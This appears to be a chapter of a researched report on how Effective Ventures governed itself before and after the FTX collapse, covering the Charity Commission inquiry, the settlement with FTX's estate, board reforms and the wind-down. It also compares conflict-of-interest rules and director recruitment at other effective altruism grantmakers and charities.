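The people who investigated Effective Ventures (EV) had much more power and money than Ben Pace. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of EV's major donors, filed for bankruptcy, and a court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison. The Charity Commission investigated EV's British charity for 17 months, and a law firm hired by EV reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Within two years of the collapse, EV had replaced every director and begun to close down.

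### Eleven projects and no chief executive

EV is a pair of charities, EV UK and EV US, each with its own board. It began in 2011 as a legal home for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name one of its projects still uses. EV grew into a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes in projects with no legal existence of their own. A new project can start quickly because the sponsor already has tax-exempt status, a bank account and a payroll. But the sponsor's directors are responsible for everything the project does, and anyone who sues over one project sues the charity that holds the money for all of them.

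In November 2022 EV housed eleven projects and three independent researchers. The projects included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studied AI policy; BlueDot Impact, which ran courses; and Longview Philanthropy, which advised donors. The others included the present-day Centre for Effective Altruism, the grantmaker EA Funds, the magazine Asterisk and the manor house Wytham Abbey.

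EV had grown very fast. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* puts EV UK's income at £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 and £140.6 million in the year after. Its staff grew from 29 to 49, and to 102 a year later. The income figures probably exaggerate EV UK's own growth, because it controlled EV US until December 2022 and may have included EV US in its accounts. That would explain why EV UK's assets fell by £41 million in the following year even though it took in more than it spent.

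The two boards had seven members in total, and Nick Beckstead sat on both. Neither charity had a chief executive, so any decision that affected the whole of EV went to the boards. Directors normally judge how someone else runs the charity, but EV's directors were running it themselves in their spare time. They gave EV more hours than most nonprofit directors give, but a director who worked four hours a week would have had only about 22 minutes for each project.

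Zach Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later published an account of what had been wrong and what EV changed. He was describing his own work, so he had reason to stress the progress, but he also acknowledged several problems. EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022 and covered the British projects, and EV US had no full-time equivalent. Nobody had written a policy for what would happen if one project took a risk that endangered the others. The boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed but had mostly not carried them out.

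Because nobody was in charge, some projects in 2022 spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect they were spending EV's unrestricted funds, which nobody had assigned to them. EV had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money, and Robinson called the episode embarrassing. A finance director with authority over every project could have prevented it by refusing to release money until the grant arrived.

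### Two trustees at the donor's foundation

Beckstead, who had investigated Redwood's first grants while at Open Philanthropy, was by then chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. Both were trustees of EV UK, which took money from the foundation. Beckstead had a greater conflict of interest than Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker on the same board, because he ran one of the charity's donors, while she was one of many employees at another.

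FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. According to the Charity Commission, EV UK's trustees sent it a serious incident report eight days later, when the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. On December 2 the trustees told the commission that they had excluded the two conflicted trustees from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. The commission opened its inquiry on December 19.

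These recusals were right, but they left fewer people to do the work just as it increased. EV US had three directors in January 2023: Beckstead, Rebecca Kagan and Nicole Ross. Because Beckstead was recused, only Kagan and Ross could handle FTX matters, and Ross also worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the projects at risk. At EV UK, another trustee resigned early in 2023 after allegations of sexual misconduct. That apparently left only Zabel and Tasha McCauley to handle FTX matters until Lincoln Quirk joined the board in May.

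MacAskill also had to recuse himself from many decisions that weren't directly about the bankruptcy, because EV could hardly approve a budget or plan a project's future without considering what it might owe FTX's creditors. By September 2023 both he and Beckstead had left. A conflict policy that works for one grant may fail when the conflict involves a donor on whom half the organization's plans depend. A board can prepare for that only by having enough unconflicted members beforehand.

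### What the Charity Commission found

The inquiry examined both whether the trustees had protected EV UK's money after FTX collapsed and how they governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts.

The Charity Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" and complied with their legal duties. They had separated the FTX money from the charity's other funds and obtained a defense against money laundering charges from the National Crime Agency. This defense protects people who need to deal with property they suspect may come from a crime.

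The commission was more critical of EV UK's governance before the collapse. The two trustees' roles at FTX's charities made it unclear whether they were acting for EV UK or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. EV UK's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but the charity gave trustees and employees no formal training or guidance on recognizing, raising or resolving them. Until October 2022 it didn't require trustees to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. The commission concluded that this had exposed the charity to risk, although no problems had arisen. It found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

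EV UK also had financial policies that it didn't follow or regularly review as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The commission accepted that EV had since fixed these problems.

A second incident report, in February 2023, concerned a safeguarding incident that involved a trustee before they joined the board. The trustees investigated and found no wider pattern, and the commission gave them formal advice on strengthening their revised procedures.

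The finding about conflicts is reassuring, but it depends on the evidence available, and a charity that doesn't ask trustees to declare their interests will have few records of the conflicts it missed. The commission did use its legal powers several times to get documents from the trustees and from outsiders, so it wasn't relying on EV's files alone. Its conclusion covers money from the FTX Foundation, and its published report doesn't discuss Open Philanthropy, where Zabel worked. The commission also didn't report on whether the trustees should have had doubts about Bankman-Fried before they accepted his money.

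EV presented the outcome favorably in its official statement, saying that the inquiry had found no wrongdoing and quoting the praise for the trustees' speed (Effective Ventures, 2024). It mentioned better safeguards against conflicts but not the earlier lack of training. Rob Gledhill, by then EV UK's chief executive, was a little more open in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (Gledhill, 2024), acknowledging the lack of a formal process for identifying conflicts. A reader there found it frustrating that a central organization in a movement that criticizes ineffective charities had lacked such basic controls. Gledhill agreed that the full report gave a more rounded picture than his summary.

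The public also had less financial information than usual during the inquiry. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Effective Ventures Foundation* shows that EV UK filed its accounts for the year to June 2022 in October 2023, 159 days late. These were the figures that mattered most to donors, because they covered the year in which the FTX money arrived. When someone asked about the missing accounts online, a trustee who had just joined thought the inquiry had caused the delay.

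### The lawyers and the settlement

Soon after the collapse, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Jason Halperin, a former federal prosecutor, led the team, which interviewed dozens of people. The team finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that employees, project leaders or trustees had known about Bankman-Fried's fraud. Halperin confirmed this publicly in a comment on Robinson's *EV updates* (2023). He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about it.

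That testimony makes the main finding very credible, but EV never published the investigation. Robinson explained that some witnesses hadn't agreed to make public what they had said in confidence, and that publishing could forfeit EV's legal right to keep its lawyers' work private. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

EV had commissioned it partly to prepare for a claim from FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the people FTX owed. An estate can try to recover gifts that a company made before it failed, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Both EV charities settled. EV UK paid $4,246,503 and EV US paid about $22.5 million, for a total of $26,786,503, which equaled everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A commenter on *EV updates* calculated that this was about 90 percent of what FTX had ever given them, and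 another noted that the remainder dated from 2018 and 2019. Robinson said that all the settlement money either came from FTX or was used with the original donor's support, so new donations wouldn't go to the estate.

In January 2023, Effective Ventures (2023) said that its British charity, EV UK, didn't rely on FTX money for its future operations. Robinson later wrote that EV had been in a financial crisis, because it had counted on millions more from FTX and might have to repay what it had already received. Both statements may be true, since the first was only about EV UK and EV US bore most of the settlement. But donors to a project that operated through both charities would have learned little from the first statement about the risk to the project.

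### New leaders and new directors

EV appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive of EV UK in November 2022 and Robinson at EV US two months later. These appointments were probably the most useful reform, because they separated running EV from overseeing it. They also reduced the number of people who had to agree on urgent decisions from seven to two. The charities hired more experienced finance staff and a full-time legal team. They also clarified their independence from each other in a written agreement, which would have been cheaper and easier to draw up before the crisis.

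Both boards had turned over completely by October 2024. Gledhill's *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (2024) reported that Zabel, McCauley and Ross had all wanted to leave about a year earlier but had stayed on, partly because EV had yet to find replacements. The job was unattractive because it was public, stressful and unpaid, and charity law makes it very hard to pay British trustees. The boards also met for an hour twice a week for many months, even after the chief executives arrived. That is eight times the weekly hours that the Alignment Research Center reported for its outside directors. Before the settlement, candidates also couldn't see the legally privileged information they needed to understand what they were taking on.

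EV now wanted directors with more experience running organizations and less background in fields like philosophy. Current directors interviewed candidates, who also answered specific prompts about conflicts of interest and wrote down any controversies that might come up. EV called the candidates' references and others it chose itself, and reviewed the candidates' social media.

The process had two weak points. EV told the leaders of its projects who the finalists were and let them object, although the new directors would oversee those leaders. It also consulted the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Ross led while she was a director of EV US. Both groups might well know something damaging about a candidate, so it made sense to ask them, and neither had a veto. But a candidate known for being tough on project leaders would presumably have drawn more objections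 than an easygoing one.

The boards' membership changed more than the directors' backgrounds did. Two of the directors in the February 2024 reshuffle, Eli Rose and Anna Weldon, worked at Open Philanthropy, EV's largest funder. Weldon later became chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which she had helped to oversee as a director of EV US. Johnstuart Winchell, a director of EV UK, had a different background, having worked at Google and a consulting firm, but he had left the board by the end of June. Robinson became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2024 while still running EV US, so he led a project he was also supposed to supervise. He admitted that separate people should hold the two jobs, and said EV had looked for a replacement but found no one suitable.

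Robinson also conceded that EV's boards, with four members in the United States and three in Britain, would have been too small if EV had intended to keep operating. He planned a board of five for the Centre for Effective Altruism once it left EV. His account of the crisis supports that choice, since each EV board had at some point had only two members who could deal with FTX.

He also concluded that effective altruism organizations undervalue professional experience relative to intelligence and shared values. A colleague who had believed the same thing tested it by listing EV's major problems and asking whether people from outside the movement had handled them better. The results were mixed, and a second person who tried the exercise got similar results. Another commenter suggested that experts who arrive after a problem has developed may do worse than they would have at the start. Both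 tallies were informal and unpublished, but they are a reason not to assume that experienced outsiders would have saved EV.

### Conflicts, spending and misconduct

New directors at both EV charities now have to declare investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships with people at EV. Directors are reminded every year and asked again before every vote. Robinson thought the culture had changed too. Directors often recused themselves when the policy didn't require it, and one who had been there before the collapse felt more comfortable prompting others to do so. Robinson worried slightly that they now did it too often and deprived the boards of useful opinions.

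Effective Ventures' latest accounts, the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), show the rules being applied. They disclose that EV UK gave £425,508 in a year to Effective Altruism Germany, which the trustee Patrick Gruban used to co-direct, and that Gruban took no part in those decisions. Before 2022, readers probably could not have learned this so easily.

The largest conflict of interest remains, although it is disclosed. According to the same accounts, Rose is still both a trustee and an Open Philanthropy employee, and has significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about EV's projects. Open Philanthropy supplied £7.1 million of EV UK's £12.1 million income in the year to June 2025. Effective Ventures listed losing this funder among its main risks and expected plenty of warning before any cut.

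The financial reforms addressed the spending that had embarrassed EV. Projects must now keep enough reserves to cover their costs for a set period. EV also clarified when a project may spend and wrote down what should happen before one runs out of money. A written scheme now lists the powers the board has delegated to the head of operations and each project leader. EV US changed its auditor, and Robinson said the advice had improved.

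EV also rewrote its policies on harassment and whistleblowing. Staff can send an anonymous report straight to either board, and can choose between male and female contacts with varying ties to effective altruism. This lets directors get information without relying on the chief executive. Robinson admitted that EV had since stopped regularly reminding staff about these channels because it was busy moving projects out, so staff may forget they can use them.

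### What a check on donors can find

EV now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. It keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. EV is also now more willing to turn down a donor for bad character, even without evidence of a crime.

Robinson thought these checks probably wouldn't have exposed FTX. EV's screening tool relies mainly on legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it can't flag a fraud that nobody has discovered. In his view, somebody would have had to send expert auditors into FTX, which a charity can't normally demand.

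In the comments on Kagan's *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024), one participant asked why anyone would expect grantees to notice what professional investors had missed. Jason, the commenter who had written about funder seats, replied that investors had less reason than charities to look for fraud. An investor who loses everything to fraud is no worse off than one who backs an honest company that fails. A charity can keep money from an honest company that later fails, but money from a fraud may bring lawsuits, investigations and public disgrace.

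Jason proposed a modest check for very large gifts: a charity could ask for independent assurance that the donor's business was real and that it kept customers' money separate. He pointed out that FTX's audit firms were minor for a company of its size, and that their reports gave no opinion on its internal controls. Reading those reports would have given a charity reason to keep the money in reserve for a while or to avoid planning around the next payment, though it wouldn't have revealed the fraud.

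EV also relied too heavily on one volatile source. A commenter on Robinson's account noted that cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply anyway, so an honest FTX might also have cut its giving. The rule against spending promised money protects a charity in either case, without requiring anyone to judge a donor's honesty.

### The critics' case

For months after the collapse, EV's directors and staff said little in public. In November and December 2022, every statement about FTX needed central approval. EV loosened the policy in February 2023, but MacAskill, who had tried several times to publish an account, didn't speak fully about FTX until April 2024. EV was following its lawyers' advice, which Robinson thought was often broader than necessary. He also thought the silence had badly damaged trust, though he wasn't sure the policy was a mistake. All the projects shared the legal risk, so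 staff who explained themselves publicly could have harmed projects that had nothing to gain from it.

Kagan was the only director who left in open disagreement. EV's notice, *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, attributed her resignation in spring 2023 to differences over the boards' strategy in the preceding months and said she planned to write about it. A year later, Kagan wrote that she had decided against a full explanation because it would have hurt her a lot and she didn't believe it would change anything. She supported the repayment and the decision to break EV up. But she believed some leaders of effective altruism had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in investigation or reform after the fraud came out.

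Kagan wanted outsiders to investigate the movement's mistakes over FTX and publish the results. She considered Mintz's work much narrower, concerned mainly with EV's legal exposure. Bensinger (2024), in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, made the same demand but later added that he had probably overstated how narrow the investigation was. Outsiders can't tell how narrow it was without seeing what EV asked Mintz to do. Kagan was unusually well placed to judge, as one of only two EV US directors who weren't excluded from FTX business. However, she named no leaders and described no particular warning.

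Journalists reported some of what she left out. *Time* magazine reported that former colleagues at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had warned MacAskill and Beckstead in 2018 that he was untrustworthy. MacAskill has said the complaints he heard were about poor management and excessive risk. Semafor, citing a single source, reported that the charity's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices that year and taken no action. Bankman-Fried was on the organization's board until 2019. If Semafor's source is right, the trustees were considering allegations against a fellow director, and friendship and shared aims make a small board least reliable in that situation.

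An anonymous critic who collected this evidence in July 2024 also objected to how EV described its reforms. Robinson had cited the replacement of the board as an example of institutional reform, but the departing directors included Kagan, who left because she thought the organization wasn't facing its mistakes. A whole board can turn over because the charity removed directors who had failed, wore out those who coped, or lost one who dissented. People left EV for several of these reasons, so complete turnover alone is weak evidence of accountability.

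Robinson gave EV's fullest reply in October 2024. He wasn't convinced that a public investigation was worth the money. Courts and journalists had already published a great deal, and the people who knew more had legal and personal reasons not to cooperate. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and report only in general terms, which wouldn't satisfy anyone who already distrusted EV. Skeptics would also reject an investigator from inside effective altruism, and he doubted that one from outside would understand the movement well enough. He added that anyone with information was now free to publish it.

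Some commenters on Kagan's post supported him with a different argument. One thought rumors are a poor way to detect fraud, so it hardly mattered how well leaders had responded to them. Another replied that "rumor" was a misleading word for former colleagues' firsthand accounts of serious dishonesty. Oliver Habryka, who had worked with Pace on the Nonlinear article, thought a detailed study of how informal warnings failed would be the best starting point for designing something better.

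Robinson's objections are convincing against an open-ended inquiry into a whole movement, but weaker against a short account of what EV's own boards did. EV could say whether its trustees discussed Bankman-Fried's conduct in 2018, what checks they made before accepting his money in 2022, and who made that decision. It presumably has the minutes, and it has already paid lawyers to collect many of the other documents. It could answer these questions without identifying anyone who spoke in confidence. The risk of a claim from FTX's estate was a much better reason for silence before the settlement than it is now.

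One commenter worried in 2024 that EV would put off answering the question until the organization had mostly disappeared, and then use its closure as a reason not to answer.

### Closing down

EV UK's trustees decided in November 2023 to turn all the projects into independent organizations, and EV announced the plan for both charities the next month. Some observers suspected the Charity Commission had pushed the trustees into this, but Gledhill denied it. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Robinson's main reason for the split was that projects with very different needs were sharing one another's legal and financial risks. He couldn't see what GovAI and Longview had to gain from being in the same charity. He also thought each project would get closer attention from a board of its own.

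He had expected the process to take one to two years, but it has taken longer. The table uses the dates in EV UK's accounts.

| Project | Left EV UK |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | November 15, 2024 |
| Forethought | February 28, 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | March 31, 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | April 11, 2025 |
| EA Funds | Began merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism on July 1, 2025 |

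Longview had left by October 2024, and EV UK had spent the last of BlueDot's fund by June 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its main remaining project. EV UK averaged 68 employees in the year to June 2025, down from 109 the year before.

Wytham Abbey was EV UK's most expensive disposal. EV UK had bought it in April 2022 for about £15 million, with the Open Philanthropy grant in which Zabel had a role on both sides. Its main funders later declined to keep paying for it as a conference venue. The trustees first offered it at the original price, then cut the price on their advisers' recommendation. It sold in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The loss of around £9 million was more than twice what EV UK repaid to FTX's estate. Some of the loss reflects a weaker property market, but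 the trustees had also accepted a building that the charity couldn't afford to run without the donor's continued support.

EV UK has also postponed its wind-down. Earlier accounts gave the expected date as "2025 or beyond", and the accounts that the trustees signed in January 2026 changed this to "2026 or beyond". The trustees hoped to move out the remaining projects within the coming year. Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* showed no dissolution as of February 2026, and the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* still lists three trustees.

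## Conflict rules and board reforms at other organizations

Effective Ventures (EV) rebuilt its governance under pressure from a regulator and a bankruptcy estate. Most of the organizations around it faced neither, so they could choose whether to change. In 2023, Julia Wise, Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald tried to work out what these organizations should change, as part of the reform project that also produced Wise's whistleblowing guide.

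### The 2023 reform project

*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) describes about two person-months of work, most of it by Wise. She interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including directors inside and outside effective altruism, leaders of effective altruism organizations, and specialists in subjects such as whistleblowing. She also read almost everything posted about reform on the Effective Altruism Forum over the previous year.

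The project published advice for boards and grantmakers and sent private advice to particular organizations. Two of these were large and already reviewing their own boards, so it would be hard to credit the project with any changes they made.

The people Wise consulted disagreed about which reforms should come first, and for many ideas, some thoughtful people expected a benefit while others expected harm. A wider range of donors seemed more clearly good but harder to achieve. Wise and Gooen also published a list of possible projects, which ranged from sharing sample policies to appointing a chief operating officer for the whole movement. They warned that this officer could easily end up either powerless or tyrannical.

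This disagreement is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a particular reform obvious. But some of Wise's interviewees ran organizations that would have had to pay for the reforms, so their doubts aren't neutral evidence.

The project had a similar problem, because two of its members worked for organizations it expected to advise. In June 2023, *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* said that recommendations to single organizations would probably focus on Open Philanthropy and EV. Donald worked at Open Philanthropy, and Wise at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was then part of EV. Gooen ran a small research institute and volunteered about five hours a week.

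A commenter objected to this overlap but said this wasn't a criticism of Wise personally. Her community health team had faced complaints about how it handled sexual misconduct, and the commenter doubted that a project she led would properly consider replacing the team. The commenter also worried that the project's original name, "task force", would make people think someone was handling reform.

Wise agreed that she shouldn't evaluate her own team and said separate investigations were looking at its mistakes. Gooen replied that the authors' connections both limited and helped the project, and that no senior leaders had commissioned it. The authors dropped the project's name.

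The advice to particular organizations stayed private, so outsiders can't tell whether it was lenient toward the authors' employers. The public list is some evidence that it wasn't, because it proposes an alternative to Wise's own team for cases that involve the leaders of EV or Open Philanthropy, since nobody should expect a team to police its bosses or its main funder.

### What the project told boards

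Julia Wise was the main writer of the advice to boards, which draws on conversations with directors and with staff who work with them. She thought two hours a month was a sensible minimum for a director once an organization has about five full-time staff, and that a crisis could take far more. The 2024 returns for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood list hours below that minimum for ARC's outside directors and well above it for Redwood's.

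She favored fixed, renewable terms because they give a director who has lost interest a natural time to leave, and colleagues a chance to suggest it. She also wanted directors to hear from junior staff, for example by interviewing them, holding office hours or going to staff events. If the imaginary charity's directors had held an office hour in February, they might have heard from the two unhappy researchers before either resigned.

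Wise weakly advised against giving board votes to employees below the chief executive, because they would be overseeing their own boss. Wise thought the chief executive could have a seat, perhaps without a vote. MIRI's head researcher chairs its board, which departs from this advice.

If a funder's employee is on the board, the other directors may want a private channel or separate meetings. Wise also saw an advantage in such a seat. A charity in legal trouble may be unable to show its funder confidential legal advice, but the funder's employee can see it as a director. That could help the charity if the funder would otherwise refuse to fund an organization it couldn't understand. She and Gooen considered dependence on one funder a more serious risk than the seat.

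Staff who had worked with boards recommended settling before a crisis which decisions need the directors' approval. They also liked objection windows, in which staff circulate a proposal and go ahead unless a director objects by a deadline. This would save time for a board as busy as EV's was after FTX collapsed. But it treats silence as consent, even from a director who never opened the email. It also suits only decisions that the board can leave to staff, and can't replace a formal vote.

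One organization with more than 40 staff estimated that coordinating its board took 20 hours of staff time a month. Another of similar size estimated about six, not counting time spent on the budget. The advice is based on the experience of the people consulted, and nobody has tested whether boards that follow it catch more problems. Fixed terms and office hours take so little effort that a small charity could reasonably try them anyway.

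### How a conflict rule for grants works

Wise also wrote about decisions on grants. An ordinary workplace policy covers an employee who hires a brother's company, but it isn't much help with these decisions. *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), another product of the reform project, points out that everyone in a grantmaker's social circle may see them as someone who can hand out money.

Coefficient Giving has a fairly complete conflict-of-interest procedure. Each grantmaker keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and must update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they mentor, and anyone who supports them financially.

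The legal team then reviews the list with the organization's leaders and sometimes with the grantmaker. It considers how strong each conflict is, whether someone else could reasonably do the work, and how likely it is to bias the decision or look unfair. The team can recommend disclosing the conflict to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the grantmaker from the investigation. Whenever an investigation or renewal begins, the grantmaker must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

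Coefficient Giving's legal team can't review a friendship that an employee hasn't disclosed, so the organization tries to make disclosure the safer choice. It never holds excessive disclosure against an employee, but it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance problem.

A conflict can also begin after the grant. *COI policies for grantmakers* recommends that grantmakers not ask out or date anyone they have funded, except perhaps once some time has passed and their roles have changed. If a relationship develops, the funder should tell the grantee that someone else will decide on any future application. Otherwise a grantee might start or stay in a relationship because it could affect their funding.

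### A friend applies for money

Nina, a hypothetical grantmaker, spends about six hours a month alone with her close friend Omar. He runs a three-person alignment group and applies to her employer for a $300,000 grant.

At Coefficient Giving, Omar should already be on Nina's list. The legal team might ask another grantmaker to assess his group, or decide that telling the approvers about the friendship is enough. Reassigning the assessment is a weaker remedy when few other people can judge the work, which is common in alignment research.

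The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, proposed a conflict-of-interest rule in a February 2020 draft, *Request for Feedback*. The draft relied more on public disclosure than on recusal because the fund's managers expected to know many of their applicants. It required recusal for a current romantic relationship with an applicant, or one that had ended less than a year earlier. Living with an applicant did not require recusal, but the fund would disclose it publicly if it made the grant.

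The draft would require Nina to disclose a friendship only if she and the friend had spent about four hours a month together over the past year, or had a joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work. She and Omar easily meet the first condition, so she would have to tell the other managers, but she could still vote.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, the evaluators, called recommenders, declared their conflicts and then voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't direct money to that applicant. If the panel decided that Omar's friendship with a recommender was a conflict, he would need another recommender to support him. One would be enough, because the fund's method favors applicants somebody is excited about over those everyone mildly likes.

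| | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund draft, 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Nina report the friendship? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides what happens next? | The legal team, with leaders | Nina and the other managers | The panel, by vote |
| Can she support the grant? | Depends on the remedy | Yes | Not if the panel finds a conflict |
| Would the public hear of the tie? | The policy doesn't promise it | Probably, if the fund makes the grant | Not from the list of grants |

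The 2021 practice does the most to keep Nina's friendship from influencing the decision, but it leaves that decision to people who may know much less about Omar's work.

### When everyone qualified has a conflict

The Long-Term Future Fund draft's main author thought recusal was a poor remedy for conflicts of interest because usually only one or two of the fund's part-time managers knew enough to assess an application, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers could spend about an hour of combined meeting time on a grant. If the expert stepped aside, the others would have to reject a promising project or take the expert's word for it. The author argued that if they took the expert's word, their votes would only reflect how much they trusted that colleague.

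He gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, as an example. He believed that Open Philanthropy staff had helped develop the projects that grew into it and that some later went to work there. He believed the same people also knew the most about the grants, and a strict rule would have penalized them for helping.

Several readers found the draft too lax. One thought a close friendship or an active collaboration should require recusal. Another pointed out that a recused manager could still supply information, while the others would have to investigate for themselves. A third wrote that the rule has achieved nothing if managers with large conflicts end up making the decision anyway.

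The author's argument is strongest for a small grant, where a second investigation might cost more than the mistake it prevents, but it is weak for a $300,000 grant. Nina could write down what she knows, including the best reasons to say no, and a paid outsider could spend two days checking it. The author's own practice was partly similar, since the managers sought more references when a grant's only strong supporters had a possible conflict.

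EA Funds, which housed the fund, later wrote a stricter policy. If a manager's tie to an applicant is as close as a best friend, the other managers vote without that manager, though they can still ask for their opinion. If nobody else can assess the application, EA Funds tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that is too difficult, it prefers to have the conflicted manager evaluate the application rather than leave it unevaluated, but its leaders first discuss extra precautions.

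Some funders decline applications that involve conflicts of interest. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that his program had funded 42 of 654 applicants, and gave "complicated conflicts of interest" as one reason good ideas had missed out. Applicants turned down for this reason may not have known their ties were a problem.

Bringing in strangers can leave a panel without enough knowledge of the field. A 2026 complaint about the Survival and Flourishing Fund illustrates this, though it wasn't about conflicts. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender wrote that many colleagues lacked experience, that most had never done the job before, and that by default they couldn't see what professional grantmakers knew about the applicants. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer.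 Staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals.

The Long-Term Future Fund's rule is now mainly of historical interest because, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers decided to step back and close it. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team. Full-time staff can investigate one another's friends more thoroughly, so the earlier justification of having only an hour per grant no longer applies.

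### Rules that outsiders can't check

An applicant who loses to Omar cannot find out whether Nina's employer followed its rule. Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of its policy but not the lists or the remedies. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft generally kept recusals and the reasons for them private. Privacy is a fair concern, since few people want donors to read about their former partners. *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests letting grantmakers withdraw without explaining why, and publishing the policy so that applicants can recognize a breach.

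One critic of the draft thought the need to disclose conflicts publicly depends on who gives the money. A few wealthy donors can ask their advisers about conflicts in private, as the owners of a private company can question its managers. The Long-Term Future Fund had many small donors, who had to rely on what it published, more like shareholders of a public company.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that round's twelve recommenders. One of them, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, served on a three-person panel called the Freedom Track. He also leads Balsa, a policy group that received $33,000 in the same round, all of it through the Freedom Track. If the fund followed its 2021 practice, he stayed out of the decision on Balsa, and one or both of the other panelists supported the grant. The announcement lists no conflicts of interest,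 so readers can't confirm this.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, held two of the six places on the Main Track panel. That panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI, and the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. One would expect this split if Bourgon and Soares had stayed out of the decision. But the fund lets recommenders talk to one another as much as they like, and it reported that they often evaluated applications outside their own track.

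MIRI received only $54,000 in 2024, when neither man was among the named recommenders. The increase may simply be because MIRI took most of the money as a matching pledge, which the fund's formula rewards. The fund could remove much of the doubt by listing, beside each grant, how many recommenders declared a conflict and withdrew, without naming the three who chose to stay anonymous in 2025.

Some recommenders disclose more than the fund does. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) disclosed that he sits on the board of Lightcone Infrastructure's former parent organization and has known everyone involved for a long time. He wrote, "So I am conflicted here," and still ranked Lightcone first among all the places to donate. Readers can discount his opinion, but if a grantmaker inside a funder disclosed a conflict and still ranked the applicant first, the applicant would get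 the money whether or not anyone discounted the opinion. Wise and Gooen warned that weak policies might encourage this kind of disclosure without changing decisions.

### Advertising for directors

Conflict rules would matter less if fewer directors and grantmakers came from the same circle. A charity can recruit directors from outside that circle by advertising board seats, but few do. According to Withers' *CC30 updated guidance on appointing new trustees* (2025), a law firm's summary of research in England and Wales, only 6 percent of trustees had applied through an advertisement. More than half of charities relied on personal contacts. The chair had recruited 29 percent of trustees, and another board member 25 percent.

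At least three organizations in or near effective altruism held open searches in 2023: Rethink Priorities, One for the World and EV. One for the World, which encourages people to give to effective charities, found more than 20 applicants it considered good enough. It wouldn't have approached some of them directly, because it would have assumed they'd refuse.

That result is encouraging, but One for the World doesn't need directors who can judge alignment research. Wise heard from organizations that wanted people with fewer ties to effective altruism but found them less willing to give the time. Effective Ventures also had to warn applicants that its trustees would be busier than most for months.

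Advertising board seats helps most when directors other than the founder write the shortlist and look for a skill the board lacks, such as reading accounts or managing a chief executive. The founder may still choose among the applicants, so advertising doesn't by itself reduce the founder's power. It doesn't guarantee independence either, since EV's boards included Open Philanthropy employees after its open search. A three-person charity could reasonably skip advertising, because reading 50 applications might take more time than its directors give the charity in a year.

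### The Good Governance Project

Grayden (2022), in *Introducing the EA Good Governance Project*, announced a free directory of people willing to join boards, a month before FTX collapsed. His career as an investor had convinced him that governance was underrated. Four months later, Grayden (2023), in *Update from the EA Good Governance Project*, counted 60 candidates with a combined 557 years of experience, or about nine years each.

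Volunteers ran the Good Governance Project until August 2024, when Stephen Robcraft took over for about one day a week (Good Governance Project, 2024). The project also began helping organizations recruit board members. Its staff can design the process, screen and score applications, and support the interviews. The project noted that chief executives have a conflict of interest when they recruit their own overseers, and that existing directors rarely have time to recruit.

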